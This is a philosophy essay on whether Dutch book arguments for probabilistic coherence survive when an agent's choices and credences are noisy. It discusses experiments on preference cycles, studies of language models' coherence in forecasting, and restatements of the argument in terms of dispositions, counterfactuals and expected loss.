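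A comparable study of credence would have to separate stated probabilities from responses to tickets. Someone's bets might be coherent with each other, and so might her stated credences, yet she could look incoherent to an experimenter who compares her bet on H with her stated credence in not-H. Feedback could also change what the experimenter is trying to measure, as it seems to have done when Chu and Chu's participants stopped reversing their preferences.

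### Cycles and random orderings

Repeated choices alone don't distinguish incoherent dispositions from noise, because researchers disagree about which pattern of choice frequencies counts as inconsistent. Loomes and Pogrebna use *weak stochastic transitivity*, which requires that a person who chooses X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, also chooses X over Z at least half the time.

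A person whose preferences vary at random can violate this rule even if every ordering she draws is transitive. Suppose she is equally likely to rank the options X, Y, Z or Y, Z, X or Z, X, Y, from best to worst. She then chooses X over Y two times in three, Y over Z two times in three, and Z over X two times in three. Her majority choices form a cycle, much as the medians of coherent credences can fail to add up to 1. The McFadden and Richter condition is more lenient in her case. Any single ordering can produce at most two of the three choices in the cycle, so the condition requires that their probabilities add up to no more than 2. Hers add up to exactly 2, so she satisfies it.

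Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober applied this more lenient rule in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). Their 18 participants chose 20 times between each pair of gambles in several sets of five. Nearly all of them made choices compatible with random draws from transitive orderings, although earlier work with similar gambles had become the standard evidence for circular preferences. Michael Birnbaum objected that the analysis treats repeated answers as independent and uses only the frequency of each choice. Someone who sometimes acted on a circular pattern and sometimes on its reverse could pass, just as an agent who is incoherent on every draw can pass the two-ticket test.

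David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna reached a conclusion less favorable to transitive preferences in *Predictably Intransitive Preferences* (2018). They built sets of gambles in which each option is likely to beat the next, and the last is likely to beat the first. For instance, one gamble might pay 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, a second 1, 6 or 8, and a third 3, 5 or 7. The first then pays more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first, each with probability 5/9. A person who always picks the likelier winner makes all three of these choices every time, so their frequencies add up to 3, which no mixture of orderings can produce. Butler and Pogrebna reported circular choices that tended to run in the predicted direction. The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, since people may have orderly preferences over most gambles and still follow a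 rule that produces circular choices on gambles designed to exploit it.

These experiments test preferences between gambles with known probabilities. They show that an experimenter can separate noise from a systematic pattern with enough repetition, but not how often people's *credences* would pass a similar test. The weather estimates that Costello and Watts collected are more relevant here, though random misreading can make even a person's average estimates incoherent.

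### Dutch book tests of language models

A language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly sampling the next word or fragment, is in some ways easier to test than a person. An experimenter can ask it the same question a thousand times in separate conversations, without earlier answers affecting later ones. Several papers from 2026 use Dutch books to test the probabilities that such models output.

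*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested three models on 30 groups of related questions about future events. Ten groups paired an event with its negation. Ten paired two wordings of the same question. The other ten asked about six successive thresholds, such as whether a share price would fall below $150, below $140 and so on, where the probability should never rise as the event becomes more demanding. When the experimenters asked each question in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and test produced violations more than half the time. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a probability of 0.50 that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and 0.55 that someone else would.

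These rates don't separate incoherence from noise. Filbry and colleagues set the models to answer with some randomness, counted any deviation as a violation, however small, and don't describe repeating the questions. Suppose a model gives 0.50 half the time and 0.45 or 0.55 a quarter of the time each, and answers independently about an event and its negation. Its average answers are coherent, but a single pair of answers fails to add up to 1 in 62.5 per cent of cases. The threshold questions are even more sensitive, because any of 15 pairs of answers may come out in the wrong order. Some of the reported failures look too large for noise this mild, such as answers of 0.35 and 0.88 about whether China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan. But without repeated answers, we can't tell how unusual they were for the model.

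The violations became much rarer when the experimenters asked the related questions within one conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 10 per cent of the groups, and Gemma 4 31B in only one group out of 30. Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting common representation to draw on between conversations. That may be so, but a model that has already answered 0.50 for an event in the same conversation can subtract that from 1 to answer the question about the negation. The result therefore shows that the model can make a second answer fit the first, but not that it would give the same first answer again.

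Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure the size of the incoherence instead of counting violations. They ask models to forecast events based on stock returns, then use linear programming, a method for finding the best solution under linear constraints, to calculate the largest profit an opponent could guarantee by betting against those forecasts. They find substantial incoherence, which grows when the events have richer logical connections. Irrelevant details in the question can make it ten times as large or more.

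A guaranteed profit calculated from single answers also includes noise. In the earlier example of posted prices, a coherent agent whose two prices had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 lost 0.056 on average. With eight exclusive outcomes and errors of the same size, the average loss from the sum of the prices alone would be about 0.11. Independent noise can therefore make the measured incoherence grow with the number of connected questions, even if the average forecasts are coherent. The effect of irrelevant details is harder to explain this way, unless the details also make the answers much more variable. To separate incoherence from noise, an experimenter could repeat each question and compare the profit calculated from the average answers with the profit from single ones.

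Researchers also propose training models on such measures. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) treats the size of the best Dutch book as a penalty, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes limited Dutch books as a training objective. If the penalty depends on single sampled answers, a model could reduce it by becoming more coherent or merely by becoming less random. *Revealed Rationality* recommends giving the model one role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. The two-ticket test needs a similar precaution because it assumes that all the responses come from one distribution.

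*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) separates a systematic fault from variation, but for a different kind of coherence. It covers any model that makes predictions and updates them on new data. Such a model's current prediction should equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after the update. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.60 now, but its own simulated updates would move that to 0.65 on average, an opponent can exploit the gap by betting before and after the update. By the paper's formula, the opponent's largest guaranteed gain here is 0.05/1.05, or just under 5 per cent of the model's initial wealth.

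To measure the gap, the method repeatedly simulates new data from the model's own predictions, updates the model, and records how far the prediction moves. The average movement should be zero, and the variation around it comes from differences in the simulated data and any randomness in the updating. The *incoherence ratio* divides the squared average movement by this variation. An accompanying test lets an experimenter check the results after every round and stop at any time without raising the risk of a false alarm. Because the method uses only the average movement, a model whose errors in opposite directions cancel out would pass, even if every update were wrong.

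## Can the argument be restated over dispositions, and does it still give a reason to be coherent?

Suppose we know from a long record of choices that an agent's switching prices are 0.60 each for a ticket on H and a ticket on not-H, and that the remaining variation in her choices is random error. She still doesn't face a sure loss from the bookie's offers, so the original argument gives her no reason to change. A defender could apply the argument to her disposition instead of her choices. He could say that she endorses a losing set of bets even when she fails to buy it, that she would buy the whole set if her responses weren't noisy, or that her disposition costs her more on average than a coherent one would.

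### Endorsing a losing set

The version about endorsement has three premises:

1. An agent's credences endorse certain bets as fair or favourable, whether or not she takes them.
2. If her credences are incoherent, they endorse every bet in some set that would lose money in every world.
3. If one set of credences endorses every bet in such a set, something is wrong with those credences.

None of these premises mentions her responses, so noise in her responses doesn't affect them.

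Skyrms and Armendt both defend a version of this argument. Armendt calls the defect "divided-mind inconsistency", which means giving the same thing two different choice-guiding evaluations at once. An agent who violates additivity has this fault, because she prices a ticket on "H₁ or H₂" differently from a pair of tickets with the same payoff. Armendt treats partial belief as a dispositional state whose effects are a good guide to it only usually, or under certain conditions, and he takes the betting story to stipulate that those conditions hold. On this reading, a noisy refusal shows that the conditions didn't hold on that occasion. He adds that the inconsistency is a flaw in the agent's evaluations and doesn't make her crazy or blameworthy. The flaw may be minor, and a large enough reward could outweigh it.

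Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, thinks that Skyrms and Armendt misidentify the flaw in an incoherent agent. They take it to be an inconsistency in how she values bets, and so in her preferences. But even a being with beliefs and no preferences would be flawed if it were more confident of P than of "P or Q".

Christensen also argues against making betting preferences part of what a belief is. Some philosophers define a belief by its typical causes and effects, including its effects on other beliefs as well as on preferences. On this view, a strong belief in P would typically produce a strong belief in "P or Q". But anyone who thinks the laws of probability are worth recommending must allow that a person can believe P strongly without believing "P or Q" strongly. Christensen sees no reason to allow this while insisting that a person who believes P strongly must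 always have the matching preference for a ticket on P.

Christensen therefore proposes that credences and bets are linked by justification. A credence of 2/3 *sanctions* a bet at odds of 2 to 1 as fair, which means that the agent should regard the bet as fair, other things being equal. She can fail to regard it as fair and still have the credence. This suits a noisy agent well, and Christensen says in a footnote that different measurements of the same credence will often disagree, as measurements do in respectable sciences.

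Christensen argues that a person could find the link between a credence of 0.6 and a price of 0.60 plausible without knowing how the probabilities of P, Q and "P or Q" should be related. This is his reply to the suspicion that the link comes from expected utility theory, which already assumes coherence. He offers the argument as intuitive support for the laws of probability, well short of proof. According to Hájek, Susan Vineberg objects that "sanctioning as fair" is vague and that the ways of making it precise bring preferences back in. Christensen himself observes in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (2001) that Dutch book arguments depend on connecting beliefs to preferences, which don't clearly belong to epistemology.

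### Two tickets or one package

The third premise moves from endorsing each bet to a fault in endorsing them all. This move assumes that a collection of bets is worth the sum of the bets' separate values, a principle that Patrick Maher and Frederic Schick, among others, have attacked. In Armendt's example, a man has $2 and would rather take a $6 cab than a $1 bus. He is willing to risk $1 to win $6 if a die shows 5, and equally willing to risk $1 to win $6 if it shows 6. But he won't make both bets, because if he lost both he would have to walk.

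In this example, the bets interfere with each other because of what the man needs money for. Christensen avoids such cases by considering only "simple agents", who care about nothing but money and value every dollar equally. Armendt has a different reply. If someone values a pair of bets at less than their sum because a double loss would hurt more than twice as much, he should also hesitate to double the stake on a single bet. But the Dutch book argument already assumes that an agent's odds don't depend on the stake, so the critic is rejecting an earlier assumption. (With random errors, the stake does affect how often she accepts a bet, but it needn't affect her underlying odds.)

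Armendt admits that his reply doesn't cover someone who values a package at *more* than the sum of its parts. It therefore works better against an agent who prices the two tickets at $0.60 each, or $1.20 for a certain dollar, than against one who prices them at $0.40 each, or $0.80 in total. He thinks plausible examples of the second kind are harder to find.

Even a simple agent's credences can lead her to value a package differently from its parts. Pruss (2019) describes two ways to calculate what a wager is worth. The direct way multiplies each payoff by the credence in the event that produces it and adds the results. For the two tickets, this gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.20. The indirect way first works out the total payoff in each world. Here the total is always 1, so if the agent is certain that either H or not-H is true, the pair is worth 1.00. The two calculations agree for coherent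 credences, but the usual Dutch book theorem relies on the direct one. An agent who used the indirect one would pay up to 0.60 for either ticket alone but refuse to pay 1.10 for the pair.

But this agent values the same ticket differently depending on what she already holds. The ticket on not-H is worth 0.60 to her if she holds nothing. If she already holds the ticket on H, adding the ticket on not-H raises the value of her holdings from 0.60 to 1.00, so it is worth only 0.40. In both cases, it adds a dollar if H is false and nothing if H is true. She values every dollar equally and has learned nothing about H, so it is hard to see why the ticket's value should change. A critic could deny that a bet's value depends only on what it adds in each world, but for a simple agent that seems a lot to give up to avoid the argument.

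Hájek reports that Maher, in the debate about bets made at different times, distinguished accepting a sure loss from choosing a dominated act and argued that only the latter is irrational. An act is dominated if some other available act has a better result in every world. Suppose the agent has already bought the ticket on H for 0.55 and the bookie now offers her the ticket on not-H at the same price. If she buys it, she is certain to lose 0.10. If she refuses, she gains 0.45 if H is true but loses 0.55 if H is false. Buying guarantees a loss but isn't dominated, because it has a better result than refusing if H is false.

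Buying neither ticket dominates buying both, but an agent who is offered the tickets one at a time never chooses between those two options in a single act. Maher's point is compatible with the endorsement version, because that version concerns what the agent's credences endorse at one moment, before she has bought anything.

### When the evaluations vary too

So far, only the agent's responses have been noisy. If her evaluations vary as well, the result depends on how they vary.

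If the agent draws a new coherent credence function for each ticket, she may endorse the ticket on H at 0.55 on one draw and the ticket on not-H at 0.55 on the next. The third premise doesn't apply, since it requires one set of credences to endorse both bets. According to Hájek, Christensen has compared a person's evaluations at different times to those of a husband and wife. If the couple disagree, a bookie can make a Dutch book against them jointly, but neither need be irrational. The comparison isn't perfect, because the noisy agent has the same evidence on both occasions and spouses may not. We can criticise the agent for being unstable, but the argument doesn't show that she is incoherent.

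The endorsement version does detect the fault in the agent who has credence 0.6 in both H and not-H half the time and 0.4 in both the other half. On every draw she endorses a losing set of bets, either buying both tickets or selling both. Her average credences and choice frequencies don't reveal this fault, because the averages are coherent and the frequencies pass the two-ticket test.

The argument is less helpful when the evaluations contain small independent errors. Such evaluations, like posted prices with the same kind of errors, almost never add up to exactly 1, so by the argument's standard nearly everyone is at fault nearly all the time. A defender could grade the faults by size or treat each momentary evaluation as an inaccurate reading of a coherent underlying credence. Christensen's remark about measurement supports the second reply only if there is a steady credence to measure.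 Thermometer readings may differ because the thermometer is imprecise or because the room's temperature is changing, and the credence may be more like the changing temperature.

Armendt faces a similar difficulty with vague beliefs, which people can make precise in ways that conflict. He thinks norms for precise beliefs regulate vaguer ones indirectly. Coherence might regulate momentary evaluations indirectly too, by applying to whatever underlying state produces them.

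Zollman and Dorst mention another possibility, a model by Ariely and colleagues in which a person's first answer is noisy but then becomes her settled credence. Noise protects her only until she answers. If she first values the ticket on H at 0.63 and the ticket on not-H at 0.54, and sticks to those values, the bookie can sell her the tickets for 0.60 and 0.50 and be certain to gain ten cents.

### What she would do without the noise

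A defender who wants to keep the connection with behaviour can appeal to what the agent would do if she weren't noisy. His premises are:

1. An agent is disposed to buy any ticket that costs less than her valuation of it, and noise only masks this disposition.
2. If an incoherent agent had no noise and were otherwise unchanged, she would accept a set of bets that loses money in every world.
3. It is a defect to have such a disposition, even if something stops it from showing.

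A glass wrapped in foam is still fragile, although it won't break if someone drops it. The foam masks its fragility, and we know how the glass would behave without it because unwrapping the glass doesn't change it. Noise masks an agent's dispositions in this way in some models but not in others, as the next table shows. The last two agents in the table choose among tickets on three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen.

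| Source of the noise | How we remove it | Her values without noise | Would she accept a losing set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trembles | She never lapses | 0.60, 0.60 | Yes |
| Random errors | The errors shrink to zero | 0.60, 0.60 | Yes |
| A draw from three coherent credence functions | She keeps one draw | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 in some order | No |
| | She uses the average | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | No |
| | She uses her switching prices | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | Yes |
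| Ten samples, with one imaginary case added on each side | She takes unlimited samples | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | No |
| | She always gets the average count | 0.36, 0.36, 0.36 | Yes |

The restatement works for trembles and random errors, where the noise-free agent is well defined. But there are several ways to remove the noise from random credences, and whether the resulting agent is coherent depends on which one is used.

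The agent who hedges her estimates, shown in the last two rows, has an internal model that gives each outcome a probability of 1/3. If we replace each count with its average, she values each ticket at about 0.361, so she would pay 0.35 for each of the three tickets and lose five cents for certain. If we instead let her take unlimited samples, the imaginary cases stop mattering and she refuses all three. Because she arrives at an evaluation by sampling, we can't expect to find that evaluation by removing the sampling.

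Defining credence by betting does not settle what the noise-free agent is like, because bets and credences can differ even without noise. Hájek lists several ways this can happen. People may have credences about matters that nobody could ever verify, so a bet on them would never pay out. A bet may have good or bad effects besides its prize. Placing it may also change the probability of what is being bet on. For example, a man may be confident that Labour will win the next election and that his wife is in a good mood. If she hates his betting on politics, placing a bet on Labour should make him less confident about her mood.

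Hájek cites his 2007 paper with Lina Eriksson for the wider objection that defining credences by betting has the same faults as defining other mental states by behaviour. We can imagine someone whose beliefs have no connection with her preferences at all, and removing the noise from her choices would not make her bet in any particular way. We would also have to give her an interest in money, remove the irritable spouse, and so on.

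Christensen says that the ideal circumstances for judging someone's beliefs are ones we choose so that her preferences match the bets her beliefs justify. If he is right, the counterfactual version depends on the endorsement version, because we need to know which bets her credences justify before we can say which influences to remove. The thought experiment is still useful for finding out how an agent who trembles values a ticket.

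### Three ways to bet against someone who doesn't know her own mind

The second premise also includes the claim that the agent would be otherwise unchanged. Zollman and Dorst give a reason to doubt this, because an agent who loses her noise may learn something about herself. They discuss *Reflection*, the principle that a person's credence today should equal the average of the credences she might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. For example, if she thinks her credence in rain is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.2 tomorrow, it should be 0.4 today.

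They compare two agents who violate this principle. Each has credence 0.5 that a coin will land heads. Each expects to become certain of heads if it does, but to stay at 0.5 if it lands tails. Each agent's expected future credence in heads is therefore 0.75, although her current credence is 0.5.

The two agents differ in what they know about themselves. The *unstable agent* always knows her own credences. If the coin lands tails, she starts to take seriously a possibility she had ruled out, that it landed heads and she failed to become certain of it. The *non-introspective agent* never considers that possibility. After tails, she is unsure whether the coin landed heads, and so also unsure whether she is certain that it did. If she knew her credence was only 0.5, she could work out that the coin had landed tails.

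Zollman and Dorst test both agents in three betting set-ups. In the first, which they call the sportsbook, the agent posts her prices and the bookie responds. Today he buys a ticket on heads from her for 0.50. If she posts a price of 1 tomorrow after heads, he does nothing more, and she loses 0.50 because she received 0.50 and owes 1.00 on the ticket. If she posts 0.50 after tails, he sells her two tickets on heads for a total of 1.00. She again loses 0.50, because she received 0.50 and paid 1.00 for worthless tickets.

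In the second set-up, the bookie makes offers and can adapt them to her answers. Today he buys ten tickets on heads from her for $5. Tomorrow he offers to sell one back for $0.99. She accepts only if she is certain of heads, so he learns from her answer which world they are in. If she accepts, he stops, and she loses $4.99 overall. If she refuses, he sells her twenty tickets on heads for $10, and she loses $5 overall.

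In the third set-up, the bookie must choose all his offers in advance and can't react to anything she does. Zollman and Dorst call a sure loss in this set-up a *fixed-option book*. The unstable agent is open to one:

| | Heads, and she is certain | Heads, but she is uncertain | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet offered today | −1 | −100 | +2 |
| Bet offered tomorrow | 0 | +7 | −3 |
| Total | −1 | −93 | −1 |

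Today she gives the middle column no credence, so she expects to gain 0.50 from the first bet. If the coin lands tails, she then gives the middle and right-hand columns a credence of 0.5 each, so she expects to gain 2 from the second bet. She takes both bets and loses money.

A bookie can't do this to the non-introspective agent. She considers only two worlds, heads and tails, and today she takes a bet only if its payoffs in the two worlds add up to zero or more. Tomorrow she uses the same rule if the coin has landed tails, but if it has landed heads, she takes a bet only if it pays zero or more after heads. So any bet she would take only after tails loses money after heads and wins a larger amount after tails. Whichever bets she takes, her total payoffs in the two worlds add up to zero or more, so she can't lose in both.

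### Reliable action as a test of one's own credences

The non-introspective agent can also defend herself against a Dutch book in the first two set-ups. If she notices that she is about to post 0.50, or that she has just refused a ticket at 0.99, she can infer that the coin landed tails and stop buying tickets on heads. But then she knows her own credence and no longer violates Reflection. Zollman and Dorst conclude that in these set-ups, either her violation disappears as soon as her actions reveal her credence, or it leaves her open to a Dutch book.

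This dilemma depends on her knowing that she reliably acts on her credences. An agent who knows this can discover any of her credences by offering herself suitable bets. But if her choices are noisy, she can take an even bet on H and still not be sure that her credence in H is at least 0.5, because it might be 0.4 and the choice a mistake. Zollman and Dorst can therefore use noise to explain how a person could remain ignorant of her own credences even after acting on them.

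How long she stays ignorant depends on how much she can learn from several choices. Suppose she buys the ticket at 0.99 with probability 0.9 after heads and 0.1 after tails, and she knows this. If the coin lands tails and she refuses once, her credence in heads should fall from 0.5 to 0.1. If the same chances apply to a second, independent offer and she refuses again, it should fall to about 0.01. Noise will keep her ignorant for long only if she rarely acts on the matter, if her errors tend to repeat, or if she doesn't know how noisy she is.

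Without noise, this agent would have a perfect test of her own credences, and using it would lead her to change them. Her choices without noise would therefore be a poor guide to the credences she has now. This problem may not arise for an agent with credence 0.6 in both H and not-H, because she would learn nothing about H by finding out that these are her credences. She would learn that she is incoherent, but not which credence to change.

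### What coherence could mean for an unreliable agent

Zollman and Dorst want to still distinguish a noisy agent whose underlying credences in heads and tails are 0.75 and 0.25 from one whose underlying credences are both 0.75. They think the simplest solution is to apply the Dutch book argument to the underlying credences and ask whether these would commit the agent to a sure loss if its choices weren't noisy.

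The restated argument must also specify what the bookie may know. He normally knows no more than the agent, and Zollman and Dorst think he should also share her cognitive limits, so that she could in principle foresee the loss. If she can only guess at her own credences, a bookie who knows them exactly seems to have an unfair advantage. But if he knows nothing about them, he can't design a losing set of bets even for someone whose credences in heads and tails are both 0.75.

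One compromise is to let both of them know her credences at the start and that she will act on her credences, but not what her later credences will be. The bookie can then make only fixed-option books. Every ordinary Dutch book at a single time is a fixed-option book, so credences of 0.75 and 0.75 still fail this standard. The unstable agent also fails it, while the non-introspective one passes. Zollman and Dorst acknowledge that these restrictions on knowledge may look chosen to get this result.

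They suggest that a condition they call *Value* may be easier to defend, because it doesn't involve a bookie. An agent satisfies *Value* if, judging by her present credences, she would be at least as happy to leave any decision she might face to her future self as to make it now. She satisfies it exactly when she is immune to fixed-option books. The non-introspective agent satisfies it because her later credences either match her present ones or are certain of the truth. For a noisy agent, the question is whether she would trust her future underlying dispositions, setting aside errors in how she acts on them.

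Value is a test of how credences change for people whose credences are coherent at each time, and it isn't much help with incoherence at a single time. To compare options under Value, we multiply each option's payoff in each world by the credence in that world and add up the results. An agent who gives H and not-H a credence of 0.6 each ranks all options exactly as an agent who gives them 0.5 each, because multiplying every credence by 1.2 doesn't change the order. Each agent could therefore safely leave every decision to the other.

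Zollman and Dorst also consider building a Dutch book from legitimate knowledge of the noise. For instance, the agent and the bookie might both see the samples she based her choice on and update on them. Zollman and Dorst leave open whether such a book exists and whether it would separate noisy coherent agents from noisy incoherent ones. In a footnote, they suggest looking for an upper limit on the expected loss from noisy credences, using bets of a standard size, but they don't know whether this would separate the two sharply either. It seems unlikely to if the amount of noise can vary, because a very noisy coherent agent can lose more than a slightly noisy incoherent one.

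### Comparing expected losses

If an agent's switching prices are incoherent, she will *probably* accept each bet in some losing set, because the bookie can set each price slightly in her favour. A defender of the Dutch book argument might make this weaker claim about behaviour before turning to expected loss, but the agent may still be unlikely to accept the whole set.

Suppose that exactly one of three outcomes will happen, and that an agent with a random error of t = 0.05 values a ticket on each at 0.36. The bookie offers her all three tickets at 0.34 each, for a total of 1.02. She accepts each offer with probability 0.6. If her responses are independent, she accepts all three with probability 0.6³, or 0.216; otherwise, that probability could be anything from 0 to 0.6. She would have to accept each independent offer with probability 0.79 to have an even chance of accepting all three.

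Her expected loss doesn't have this problem. It is 0.6 × 0.02, or 1.2 cents, whichever outcome happens and however her responses are related. An argument based on this kind of loss might go as follows:

1. For a given amount of noise, coherent switching prices make the agent's worst expected loss as small as possible.
2. Other things being equal, a disposition with a smaller worst expected loss is better.
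3. So she has a reason to have coherent switching prices.

The first premise is easy to prove for tickets on H and not-H if her noise is the same for both and doesn't depend on her switching prices. Suppose the bookie can either sell her both tickets or buy both from her. If she raises both switching prices by a cent, he can raise his selling prices by a cent, sell just as often, and earn two cents more on each pair. If she lowers them by a cent, he can lower his buying prices by a cent and gain the same amount. The two strategies are equally profitable for him when her switching prices add up to 1, and any other total makes one of them more profitable than it is at 1. At t = 0.05, lowering both switching prices from 0.60 to 0.50 reduces her worst expected loss from 10 cents to 2.8.

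The loss must occur in each world separately. If we averaged over worlds as well, we would condemn coherent agents who are merely wrong about the chances.

It is reasonable to care about expected loss. Hájek points out that a sure loss isn't the worst kind, since anyone should prefer losing a penny for certain to a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. But an agent with a smaller worst loss doesn't necessarily do better against every offer the bookie could make. The next table gives the average results for two agents with t = 0.05. Each agent's average is the same whether H is true or false.

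| Price of each ticket | Switching prices 0.60 and 0.60 | Switching prices 0.50 and 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | +0.095 | +0.073 |
| 0.55 | −0.073 | −0.027 |

When each ticket costs 0.45, the pair costs 0.90 and pays a dollar, and the incoherent agent profits more because she refuses these bargains less often. With the same noise, no coherent pair of switching prices would do as well as hers in both worlds at this price. If the bookie charged 0.45 on more than about 68 per cent of occasions and 0.55 on the rest, she would do better overall than the coherent agent.

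This revives the objection that incoherent agents are also open to sure gains. Hájek replies that coherent agents can make sure gains too. That is true of the agents in the table if their responses are fixed, since either would buy both tickets at 0.45 each and gain 0.10. With noisy responses, the coherent agent misses some of the gains that the incoherent one makes. Incoherence is then an advantage on generous offers and a disadvantage on hostile ones, so the argument works only if there is a reason to give more weight to the hostile offers.

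The usual reason to be coherent is that the bookie is an opponent. Hájek describes a formal version of the posted-price argument, based on work by Teddy Seidenfeld and de Finetti, in which the agent plays against a "Dutchman" who wins whatever she loses. He can always choose to bet nothing, so she can never expect to come out ahead. If he instead makes offers to a noisy agent, the best she can do is limit her average loss, and in the two-ticket case coherent switching prices do that.

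But most people don't constantly face a bookie who is trying to exploit them. Hájek compares the threat of a bookie to the possibility of a painful death in Venice. You can avoid dying there by never going, but it would be foolish to stay away without considering how likely such a death is and what you would miss. Someone who usually meets fair or generous prices could do well even if her switching prices for buying add up to more than 1. She would have a reason to be coherent if she expected enough hostile offers, or if she couldn't tell which kind to expect and wanted to limit her worst result. This reason is practical and depends on her circumstances, whereas probabilism is meant to apply to everyone's beliefs, including those of people who never bet.
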